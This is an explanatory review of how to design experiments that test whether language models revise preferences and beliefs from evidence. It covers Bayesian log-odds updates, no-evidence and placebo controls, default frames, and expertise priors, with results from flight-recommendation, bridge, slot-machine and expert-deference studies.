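# Default frames and expertise priors in experiments on whether language models revise their preferences and beliefs

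## What a preference-revision experiment tries to show

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants such as GPT-5 and Claude are language models with extra training in following instructions. When a user asks such a model to choose between options, it usually does, and its choices tend to follow a pattern. For example, it might keep picking the cheaper flight. Preference-revision experiments test whether evidence can change that pattern. Researchers have no settled name for these experiments and use terms such as "belief updating" and "belief shift". The question matters in practice because an assistant that books travel for someone has to work out what that person wants from their earlier choices.

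In the basic design, the experimenter measures a model's choice, gives the model some evidence, and measures the choice again. If the choice has moved in the direction the evidence supports, the experimenter would like to conclude that the model revised its preference or belief. Revision here means a change in a preference or belief caused by the content of the evidence. A model has not revised anything if it answers differently because the prompt got longer, or if it already favoured the answer before receiving the evidence.

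Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used nearly the simplest form of this design in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models about moral dilemmas, safety requests or political issues, then repeated the question after the model had debated, faced a persuader, read long texts or done web research. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political questions after reading alone. These shifts are large, but a before-and-after comparison alone shows only that answers changed, not how many would have changed after ten rounds of talk about something else.

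### The bridge, and whose preference is at stake

In an invented case, a language model advises a client who owns an ageing road bridge and must choose between two repair plans. Both meet the legal standard, but one leaves the bridge stronger and the other keeps more lanes open during the work. The model can judge the plans by structural safety, which an engineer would put first, or by disruption to traffic. Each of these is a frame, meaning a consideration used to judge a choice. Rewording the question does not change the frame. The client's past choices on other bridges show which frame the client cares about.

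The experimenter first asks the model for a recommendation without showing it the client's past choices, then shows it the record of those choices and asks again. If the record shows a client who kept traffic moving every time, and the model switches from the stronger plan to the less disruptive one, the model seems to have learned from the record. If the record instead shows a client who puts safety first, and the model recommends the stronger plan, the result is much harder to interpret, because models may lean towards the specialist's frame before they see any evidence (an expertise prior).

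The experimenter sees only a choice, which could reflect the model's own preference or its belief about the client's preference. The model's own preference is what it would pick if the decision were its to make. Its belief is an estimate of what the client would pick, and it could be correct even if the model itself favours the opposite plan. Which one the choice reflects depends largely on the wording of the question. "Which plan is better?" tends to elicit the model's own preference, and "Which plan would this client pick?" its belief about the client. "Which plan do you recommend?", probably the most natural wording, mixes the two.

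Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured judgements about self and other separately in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, though for beliefs about a person's worth and ability rather than for preferences. They trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, each written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. Some models learned the reactions as their own replies and others as the thoughts of a person called Sam. A questionnaire then asked about the model itself or about Sam. Training on Sam's thoughts moved judgements about Sam more, and training on the model's own replies moved judgements about the model more. But this interaction was only 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points in the three models tested, against a total shift of around 20 points from own replies. So training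 can shift the two judgements by different amounts, but in these models they mostly moved together.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) splits a decision into the belief about what the user wants, a policy that gives each option a probability, and the action the model takes. Different beliefs can lead to the same policy, and different policies to the same action, so whether a changed answer shows a changed belief is a separate question. The result also depends on whether an experiment measures statements or actions. Geng and colleagues compared what models stated with what they did when a task forced them to act, such as stating support for veganism versus booking a vegan restaurant. In the debates, GPT-5 shifted more in its statements than in its actions (54.7% against 40.6%), while Claude Sonnet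 4 shifted more in its actions (40.0% against 24.9%).

### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

The experimenter can put the client's past choices in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, and the evidence is gone once the conversation ends. Alternatively, the experimenter can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of the client's decisions. This changes the weights, so the effect carries into every later conversation. Geng and colleagues used the prompt, while Wu and colleagues used fine-tuning.

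The three steps work for both prompt and training experiments, but a positive result means something slightly different in each. A prompt experiment tests whether the model can use what it has just read, while a training experiment tests what the model learns from a set of examples, including things the examples never mention. For example, the models that learned to react as an incapable person also answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models with the opposite training, on factual questions they had answered correctly.

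### What an ideal update looks like

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far a belief ought to move. Write T for "the client cares most about traffic", S for "the client cares most about safety", and E for the record of past choices. In odds form the rule is:

P(T | E) / P(S | E) = ( P(T) / P(S) ) × ( P(E | T) / P(E | S) )

The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, how much more likely T seemed than S beforehand. The second is the Bayes factor, how much more probable this record would be from a client who cares about traffic than from one who cares about safety. If both clients would have produced the record equally often, the Bayes factor is one and the odds should not change.

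The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the new log-odds equals the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the Bayes factor. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures how much weight a model gave a piece of evidence by subtracting the log-odds before the evidence from the log-odds after it.

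The choice of scale affects how large an update appears. Evidence with a Bayes factor of four should raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, and a probability of 0.9 to about 0.97. The first update is about four times the second in percentage points, but both are 1.39 in log-odds because the evidence was the same. Someone who compares percentage points will wrongly conclude that a model starting at 0.9 barely responded to the evidence.

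An ideal update, then, goes in the direction the evidence supports, by an amount that depends on the evidence and not on where the model started. The order of the items should make no difference. However, when the unknown is a rate rather than a choice between two hypotheses, two models with identical answers in the first step can be right to respond differently in the third. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An ideal observer who starts from a uniform prior and has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a (k+1)/(n+2) chance of heads. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both give 0.5, but after one more head the first moves to 0.6 and the second to 0.51.

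Real models do respond to evidence, often too much. Igoe and colleagues showed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, up to sixteen experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked for its probability as the results came in. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability, refuting results lowered it and inconclusive ones changed it little. But every model's estimated updates were larger than the results justified. The worst model, a version of the open model Qwen3 that answers without reasoning first, made updates about eight times too large. Only one model, which the team had trained for the task, had error bars that included the correct size.

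### No-evidence runs and placebo runs

Measuring any of this requires knowing the model's prior, which a no-evidence run estimates by asking the same question without the evidence. Igoe and colleagues asked about each hypothesis before showing any results, because a stated probability alone doesn't show whether a model used the evidence or fell back on its prior. It is safest to do the no-evidence run in a fresh conversation, because a model that has already committed to an answer may repeat it to stay consistent.

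A placebo run replaces the evidence with irrelevant text of similar length and form. In the bridge example, the placebo could be a record of the paint colours the client chose for other bridges' railings, laid out just like the record of repairs. If the recommendation shifts as much after the paint record as after the repair record, the content of the repair record had no effect. The log-odds after the evidence minus the log-odds after the placebo measures the effect of the evidence's content. The difference between the placebo run and the no-evidence run measures the effect of the extra text itself.

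Li and colleagues wrote a belief directly into a model's internal activity, then tested whether new evidence would undo it. Sixteen new coin tosses undid the belief in the two models with 8 billion parameters. A placebo passage of the same length, about a town library, left it in place, so the extra text alone can't have caused the change.

Training experiments also need a placebo, and the best argument for one comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained some models on replies that expressed worthiness in response to events, and control models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. After training, the control models chose the answers of someone who feels worthy 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points more often. Training on the replies expressing worthiness added a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. Someone who only compared the worthiness-trained models before and after training would have attributed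 the whole rise to the belief in the training data.

### The flight-recommendation task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest worked example. In the study, models acted as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. The user then told it whether it was right and which flight the user preferred. The evidence is in the prompt, and it bears on the model's belief about the user rather than the model's own taste in flights.

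Each simulated user has a hidden preference for every feature, set at one of five levels from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. The user scores each flight by multiplying each feature's value by the matching preference and adding the results, then chooses the flight with the highest score. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without feedback, so that it could not do well by remembering answers.

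The reference for comparison was a small program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. When the real user picks a flight, it rules out every candidate who would have picked a different one and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged, which is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of one or zero. It then makes recommendations based on the average preferences of the remaining candidates. A language model doesn't have to do this well, but the program shows how much could be learned from the user's choices.

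Accuracy on the new flights, in per cent (guessing gives 33):

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

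The small models learned almost nothing. Llama 3 70B was the exception, gaining 13 points, more than the human participants did (on a subset of 48 users). These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the flat scores are weak evidence about current systems. Gemma 2 9B, at least, did about as poorly when it was given step-by-step reasoning, flights described as bare numbers, or thirty rounds instead of five. More surprisingly, giving it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences didn't improve its recommendations either. They stayed at 38%, while recommendations that the researchers computed from its stated beliefs rose from 48% to 62%, so part of the problem was in how the model turned its beliefs into choices.

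Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 sample conversations. In one version, oracle teaching, the assistant in the samples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have, including its early mistakes. The models learned more from the samples with these mistakes. After five rounds, the oracle-taught Gemma, Llama and Qwen reached 61%, 62% and 53% accuracy, and the Bayesian-taught ones reached 76%, 75% and 68%. Random mistakes did not have the same effect, as Gemma reached only 45% when trained on correct answers with 40% random errors. The skill also carried over to hotels, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% untrained to 53% with oracle teaching and 66% with Bayesian teaching.

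Tsvilodub and colleagues later tested the same Gemma models and found the same ordering. The Bayesian-taught model matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the oracle-taught model matched it 69% of the time. The training taught the models a way of using evidence, but the evidence about any future user still has to come from the prompt.

The simulated users differed from real people in that every combination of tastes was equally common, including a preference for long, expensive flights, so a fixed guess about what travellers like gains little. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prior before any interaction was that users want cheap,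 short and early flights. It fits Gemma 2 9B less well, because its stated prior was mostly neutral apart from favouring fewer stops, though a model's stated prior may differ from the one it acts on.

When 500 real people took the user's place, the untrained models did well from the start and did not improve. The researchers attributed this to people having predictable tastes. To check, they tested simulated users again, keeping only the preferences that real participants had reported. Untrained Gemma scored about 60% on those, against 37% on the full set. They also scored the assistants on new flights, using the real participants' stated preferences as the right answers. Untrained Gemma began ahead of every other assistant, including the Bayesian one, but got worse over the rounds.

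## How a default frame can be mistaken for learning

In the flight task with real people, the untrained models did well because their first guess was good, not because they learned. The same can happen with the bridge. Suppose a model with no evidence about the client judges the repair plans by safety 80% of the time and by traffic the other 20%. Safety is its default frame, the one it uses most often when it has no evidence about which to use. The target frame is the one the evidence supports, and the target share is the fraction of the model's choices that follow it. If the target frame is also the default, the target share will be high even if the model ignores the evidence.

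### The bridge in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Cost and other factors sometimes decide the choice, so a client who cares most about safety picks the stronger plan 60% of the time, and a client who cares most about traffic picks it 40% of the time. A record in which the client picked the stronger plan both times is therefore 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as probable from the first client as from the second. After reading this record, the model judges by safety 90% of the time. An experimenter trying to show that the model can learn a client's concern for safety would report a success.

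Another experimenter shows the same model a record of two less disruptive plans. This record supports judging by traffic just as strongly, but the model does so only 35% of the time. It still prefers safety in most cases, so the experimenter reports that it failed to learn.

| Evidence | Target share before | Target share after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For safety | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
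| For traffic | 20% | 35% | 15 | 0.77 |

The model moved about as far in both experiments, and its results almost exactly matched what Bayes' rule requires, 90% in the first and 36% in the second. Two past choices are too little evidence to overturn a four-to-one default. An ideal observer would need a Bayes factor of 36, or about nine consistent choices, to bring traffic up to 90%. A model that ignored both records would still have scored 80% in the first experiment and 20% in the second, so most of the gap between the "success" and the "failure" existed before either experiment began.

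Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper about agents built on language models. An agent starts with knowledge from pretraining, and unless researchers separate that knowledge from what it finds out, "improvement due to priors could be mistaken for learning". The paper's proposed test requires the agent's predictions to improve more than those of a control agent that receives no observations, which is a kind of no-evidence run.

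### The weight of the prior and the weight of the evidence

Economists have a standard way to measure how much of an answer comes from the prior and how much from the evidence. It goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, who tested whether people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs and found that inexperienced or financially unmotivated participants did. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, sets out the model behind Grether's analysis. It is Bayes' rule in odds form, with one exponent on the prior odds and another on the likelihood ratio (the Bayes factor). Taking logarithms turns the exponents into weights:

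log-odds of the choice = a × prior log-odds + b × log-likelihood ratio of the evidence

Researchers add a constant and an error term and estimate a and b by regression. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. If a is below 1, the person neglects the prior. If b is below 1, they infer too little from the evidence, and if it is above 1, they infer too much. A negative b would mean they move away from what the evidence supports.

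Benjamin's review includes an example that the psychologist Ward Edwards used in 1968. One urn holds 70% red chips and the other 30%. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. The probability that it is the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. Both urns were equally likely at the start, so the prior log-odds is zero and a drops out of the equation. Answers of 70% and 80% therefore correspond to b values of about 0.25 and 0.41. Benjamin concludes from many such experiments that people underweight both the prior and the evidence, though not in every task. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a at 0.68 and b at 2.20 from its own experimental data, so its participants underweighted the prior but overweighted the evidence.

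The bridge model doesn't start from even odds. If every trial is like the first experimenter's, with safety as both default and target and evidence of the same strength, then every trial gives the same equation:

2.20 = a × 1.39 + b × 0.81

This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different models satisfy it:

| a | b | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Combines its default and the evidence correctly |
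| 1.58 | 0 | Ignores the evidence and leans harder on its default |
| 0 | 2.71 | Drops its default and overreacts to the evidence |

Running a thousand more trials would measure the 2.20 more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between the rows. Varying the strength of the evidence would make it possible to estimate b, but the effect of a fixed default would still be included in the regression's constant. Comparing these trials with ones in which the evidence opposes the default would separate the default from learning.

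Subtracting the result of a no-evidence run isolates the effect of the evidence only if a stays at 1 when the evidence is in the prompt. If the no-evidence run shows that the model starts at 80%, subtracting the log-odds of 80% from the log-odds of 90% leaves 0.81, which is exactly what the evidence was worth. In the second row of the table, however, a rises above 1 because something about the longer prompt strengthens the default, and the subtraction wrongly counts that increase as an effect of the evidence.

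The regression also needs a likelihood ratio for the evidence. The experimenter can calculate it for urns, but for a client's record someone has to assume how often each kind of client picks each plan, as with the 60% and 40% above. Asking the model for these figures works badly, at least with older models, because the resulting ratio can be infinite, which a regression can't use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) collected models' estimates of how likely doctors and nurses are to perform surgery. The likelihood ratios were infinite in 99.3% of cases for GPT-4o and in every case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the models gave the nurse a probability of exactly zero.

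*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model asked directly for the log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. The method worked better when the model rated how typical the evidence would be of each hypothesis, in separate calls and on a scale from 0 to 10, and the scores were converted with a floor that kept a zero from producing an infinite weight.

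### A program that was right from the start

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) checks its results for this confound. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a world that an agent sees only in part. It specifies the hidden states, what each action does, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. The paper's system, Pinductor, gives a language model a description of a small game and recordings of 10 to 50 plays, and asks it to write the POMDP as a program. Pinductor scores the program on how well it predicts the recorded observations and sends the failures back to the model for repair. It then uses the program to plan moves in the real game, and the model makes further repairs as new recordings come in.

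A correct program could come from the recordings or from the model's training data. Training data is a plausible source because several of the games come from MiniGrid, a public library of simple grid worlds. Even when the researchers replaced the meaningful names with vague ones, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. They point out that a mention doesn't prove that the model relied on memorized material.

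As a first check, they compared the full system with a single call, in which the model writes one program that the system uses without repairs. They also compared the single-call programs with each game's true rules, state by state.

| Game | Wins, single call | Wins, full system | Single-call programs with exactly the right rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 49% | 60% | 44 of 50 |
| Empty | 30% | 100% | 43 of 50 |
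| Corners | 14% | 83% | 42 of 49 |
| Four rooms | 5% | 80% | 40 of 49 |
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 5 of 50 |
| Unlock | 11% | 53% | 5 of 46 |

Six and colleagues take the rise in wins, particularly on Lava and Four rooms, as a sign that the system learns from data. On Block, where the agent moves numbered blocks between stacks, repair hardly helped because the first program was already good. The 11-point gain there could easily be noise, as the full system played only 30 games.

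The last column makes some of the larger gains less convincing too. On Empty, a room with nothing in it but a goal, most of the first programs already had the rules right and yet won only 30% of games. Whatever took the system to 100%, it was mostly not the discovery of the rules. It may have been a better guess about where the agent starts, which the program also supplies and the audit left out. The same goes for Four rooms. Lava and Unlock are better evidence, because there the first programs usually had the rules wrong. (The count for Block is itself shaky. When the researchers sent one identical request fifty times, only 36% of the programs were exact.)

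The single call's prompt already includes the recordings, so it isn't a no-evidence run either. As a baseline, it shows what repair and further play add to a first attempt, whereas the control agent that Amayuelas and colleagues propose would write its program without seeing any plays.

The second check is more revealing. In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns. A command to move past the end of the row leaves it where it is, but a programmer could just as well have made it wrap around to the other end. None of the 780 recorded steps includes a move past the end, so the recordings fit both rules equally well. Nevertheless, 8 of 10 runs had exactly the right rule after the first stage of repairs.

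Six and colleagues do not conclude that the model learned the rule in the 80% of runs where its score suggests it did, because the model may simply favour the blocked rule. In the regression, the log-likelihood ratio is zero, so its product with b is also zero, and the data cannot have favoured the right rule over the wrong one. The written description may have helped the model, though, because it includes the instruction to work out "when an action does nothing".

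Actual play let the gripper reach the edge, which supplied the missing evidence, but the model was right about the edge most often before it had any. The two runs that started with the wrong rule kept it through all three games. Three of the eight that started with the right rule switched to the wrong one, and only one of those switched back.

The model did learn some things from recordings. In another test, the researchers removed the description, the rewards and the name of the game, and asked the model what the recordings showed. For Block, it worked out in every run that there were six blocks in stacks, and which actions picked them up and put them down. It never recognised MineSweeper. A model can therefore learn a good deal from data and still get one particular correct answer from its default.

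### Cues and second thoughts

Evidence can also raise the target share through its vocabulary alone. A record of bridge repairs will mention cracks, load ratings and inspections whichever plans the client chose, and those words might push a model towards safety. This could produce the second row of the table above, where a = 1.58 and b = 0. A placebo record about railing paint would not detect the effect because it contains none of those words. A stricter placebo keeps the engineering vocabulary but shows a client who chose each kind of plan equally often. If the target share still rises from 80% to 90%, the client's choices did not cause the increase.

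Answers can also change just because someone asks again. If half of the bridge model's traffic answers switch to safety when it is asked again, and none switch the other way, its safety share rises from 80% to 90% without any evidence. An experimenter who retests only the cases where the model first chose traffic will also see more safety answers the second time, because of regression to the mean, even if nothing has changed.

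Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured how much models' answers change without new evidence. They gave five models 908 film reviews, asked for a rating from 1 to 10 for each, and compared the answers with the true ratings. They then showed each model the same review with its first answer and asked whether it agreed or disagreed. The second answers were worse for every model, with mean squared error rising by between 5.1% (Mistral Large) and 29.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

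As a control for random variation, the models also rated the reviews again without seeing their first answers. Both versions were run ten times. The fresh ratings were about as accurate as the first ones, while the ratings made after seeing the earlier answer had 7.9% to 28.7% more error than the fresh ones. So the extra error came from showing the models their earlier answer and inviting them to reconsider it.

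The invitation to reconsider explains part of this. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less, and the ratings still got worse, but by a smaller amount. In a preference-revision experiment, asking "Would you like to reconsider?" after showing the evidence therefore causes some change by itself.

The direction of the change matters more than its size here, because if a model's default is also the target, a drift towards it would look like learning. Tao and colleagues found signs of such a drift. They converted the models' explanations into numerical vectors and averaged those from the fresh attempts to represent each model's typical answer. After reconsidering, all five models gave explanations closer to this average than their first ones. However, they measured this on a multiple-choice maths task where accuracy hardly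 changed, not on the film ratings. They also accept that other mechanisms, such as anchoring on the earlier text, could explain the ratings.

An improvement on the second attempt is no better evidence of learning than a decline is. Human annotators who did the same film task reduced their error by 17.8% on average, also without new evidence. The five models are now old, and the only newer ones that Tao and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, did just the maths task, where their accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points on the second attempt. It is unknown whether current models still get worse at rating films, but the control is easy to run, since it only requires asking twice without new evidence and measuring the change.

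### Learning that the target share hides

The second bridge experimenter made the opposite mistake and missed an update. When the default opposes the target, a model can respond correctly to the evidence and still choose the target less than half the time. This error is most likely when the experimenter counts a trial as a success only if the model's usual answer flips.

A ceiling can also hide learning. If the model judges by safety 97% of the time before it sees the record, the same two past choices should take it to 98.6%, which is one or two extra answers in a hundred trials, too few to notice. If the model chooses safety in all hundred trials to begin with, its estimated log-odds are infinite and the experimenter cannot calculate any change from them.

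A related problem arises when a model always picks the frame it thinks more likely, instead of picking each frame as often as its belief would suggest. Suppose it gives safety a probability of 80%. Two choices for traffic should lower that to 64%, but the model would still pick safety every time. Its answers would all switch to traffic only after the fourth consistent choice for traffic. Until then, the model would seem to ignore the evidence, even though each choice had lowered the probability it gave to safety.

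*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports an experiment in which the default came from the prompt and hardly changed. GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for up to 50 rounds as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich persona had $10,000 and instructions to avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks. One machine paid out 50% of the time, another paid out 35% of the time, and a third started with a 40% chance of winning that rose after each loss. The model wasn't told which machine it was playing.

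The poor persona played 37.4 rounds on average and the rich one 1.1. The poor persona played longer on all three machines, so the difference cannot mainly reflect what the model learned about each one. On any single machine, though, the difference could be mistaken for learning. Patient play does better on the third machine, so the poor persona's long sessions there look as if the model discovered a good strategy. The 35% machine loses money, so the rich persona looks as if it learned to leave, but it usually stopped in the first round without betting and had no outcomes to learn from.

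In each round the model also rated the risk from 0 to 100. For the poor persona, this score stayed near 65, and its rank correlation with the round number was 0.032. A correlation of zero means no trend, and one means a consistent rise. The correlation was 0.320 for the middle persona, whose score rose slightly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. It was 0.484 for the rich persona, but those sessions lasted only one or two rounds, too few for the correlation to mean much. Dubedy concludes that the model's beliefs barely update and that the starting persona dominates.

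The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion. A learner's estimate of the risk doesn't have to rise or fall steadily. Wins push it one way and losses the other, and Dubedy pooled three machines that should lead a learner to different conclusions, so real updates could cancel out. The score might also reflect how daring the persona is rather than what the model believes about the machine.

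GPT-4.1's fairness ratings are a better test of learning than its flat risk score, because they are about the machine itself. They averaged 60.0 on the fair machine and 54.3 on the 35% machine, so the outcomes had some effect, but a small one given the amount of evidence in a long session. The results of fifty typical rounds on the 35% machine are about ten times as probable on that machine as on a fair one, yet the model called it "likely biased" in only 2% of rounds and was uncertain in 93%. The model probably did learn too little from the machines.

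## How strongly models favour expertise before any evidence

The bridge model's 80% default for safety was invented, but an expertise prior could produce a real default. Such a prior can take three forms. A model may give a source more weight because the prompt calls it an expert, treat a user differently because the user seems to be an expert, or judge a case as a specialist would even though the prompt mentions no expert.

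In the bridge case, a model might defer to a note from a structural engineer (trust in expert sources), defer to a client who mentions an engineering degree (trust in expert users), or put safety first for a client who mentions no such degree (judging as a specialist). Evidence of one habit is not evidence of the others. Only judging as a specialist would give a model its default frame. The two kinds of trust matter when the prompt contains an expert, or something that sounds like one. Researchers have mostly studied trust in sources.

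### Trust in a source labelled expert

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes/no questions along with answers supposedly from experts, friends or other language models. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The questions came from three public datasets, 300 from each: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgement). The supposed answers came without reasons. For example, a prompt might say that nine domain experts had all answered no. The researchers chose at random whether the supposed answers were right.

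When nine experts were all wrong, the models gave the experts' answer 36.5% of the time on BoolQ, 39.0% on StrategyQA and 63.9% on ETHICS. When nine language models were all wrong, the figures were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%, and friends had about as much influence as language models. Because some of these answers were the models' own mistakes, the difference between the expert and language-model rates is more informative than either rate alone. Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, so most of the 16.0% may have had nothing to do with the advice.

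A second experiment set one human, either a friend or a domain expert, against one language model that always gave the opposite answer. Each question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the language model right. Bajaj and Tiganj compared each of the tested model's answers with the one it had given without advice (a no-evidence run) and looked at which way the changed answers had moved.

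| Dataset | Answers that changed, with an expert | Of these, towards the expert | Answers that changed, with a friend | Of these, towards the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.1% | 91% | 4.1% | 40% |
| StrategyQA | 7.1% | 95% | 4.0% | 38% |
| ETHICS | 12.7% | 81% | 9.5% | 28% |

Among the few answers that changed, calling the human an expert instead of a friend multiplied the odds of a move towards the human by 14.45 (95% confidence interval 10.99 to 19.02). The human contradicted the model's original answer in half of the trials, so the table implies that an expert who contradicted the model on BoolQ persuaded it about 13% of the time, and a friend about 3%. On ETHICS, the rates were about 21% and 5%. The expert label therefore made the human roughly four times as persuasive, but the models usually kept their answers.

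An expert could sway the model even when wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, the researchers could also read the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". When a wrong expert was contradicted by a language model with the right answer, the log-odds still moved 2.98 towards the expert's answer. A wrong friend moved them by 0.09. Under Bayes' rule, a shift of 2.98 corresponds to evidence with a Bayes factor of about 20, but the expert gave only a one-word answer with no reasons.

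Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge that they measured sensitivity to labels, not whether models learn how reliable a source is. No real experts took part, and the models had no chance to find out that the supposed experts were right only half the time, which limits what can be concluded about trust in a source with a track record. Sensitivity to labels is still a problem for preference-revision experiments, because a single word in the evidence can change a model's answers regardless of the rest of the evidence.

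### Separating the label from the disagreement

A model that gives in to an expert might have given in to anyone. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested this with 1,989 yes/no questions on medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model had answered, they asked it to reconsider using only the excerpt. In most conditions they added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and varied what the prompt said about that assistant:

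| Condition | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| No source | Nothing |
| Anonymous | Another assistant gave the opposite answer |
| No special expertise | The same, plus that it has no special expertise in the field |
| Expert | The same, plus that it specialises in the field |
| Neutral detail | The same, plus that it answered in a separate session earlier that day |

The condition without a source shows how often answers change just because the model is asked again, which is the drift that Tao and colleagues found in film ratings. Subtracting this rate from the rate in the anonymous condition leaves the effect of disagreement, and subtracting the anonymous rate from the expert rate leaves the effect of the sentence about expertise. But that sentence both calls the assistant a specialist and makes it more concrete by giving a detail about it. The neutral detail also makes the assistant more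 concrete, so the difference between the expert and neutral conditions is closer to the effect of expertise alone.

The table gives the percentage of answers that each model reversed. Tang and Lin tested the last four models on only 250 questions, with a different prompt layout, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above them.

| Model | No source | Anonymous | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
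| GPT-4o mini | 3.4 | 11.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1 | 18.1 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reversed nearly a quarter of its answers when an expert disagreed, only 2.6 percentage points more than when an anonymous assistant did. That increase came from the contract questions. On medicine and science, the expert label lowered reversals by 2.5 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reversed fewer answers with the label. Anonymous disagreement had very little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, but the expert label doubled its reversals.

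GPT-5.6 Terra reversed 10.0% of its answers when the prompt added only a neutral detail, that the other assistant had answered earlier that day. Nearly half of the apparent effect of expertise therefore came from adding any detail about the source, and the remaining 3.6 points are barely significant (p = 0.049). GPT-4o mini, by contrast, responded mostly to expertise. On a separate set of 500 questions, it reversed 3.0% of its answers for an anonymous assistant, 4.4% with the neutral detail and 7.4% for an expert.

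A source that disclaims special expertise is a bad baseline for an expert, because the disclaimer itself lowers trust. In the subset that tested it, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 8.1% of its answers for the self-declared non-specialist, 19.3% for the anonymous assistant and 21.9% for the expert. The expertise effect is therefore 13.8 points when measured against the non-specialist, but only 2.6 points against the anonymous assistant.

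Most of these prompts also contained filler sentences to equalise their length, in amounts that varied between conditions. In the cleanest comparison, Tang and Lin removed the filler and gave the anonymous and the expert source the same two-sentence argument, so that only the sentence about expertise differed. That sentence raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four newer models, the increases were between 1.2 and 2.4 points. None of these was significant alone, but they averaged 2.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The expertise label therefore does have an effect, but a good deal smaller than Bajaj and Tiganj's odds ratio might suggest. The studies are only loosely comparable, because Tang and Lin's expert was another AI assistant, not a human.

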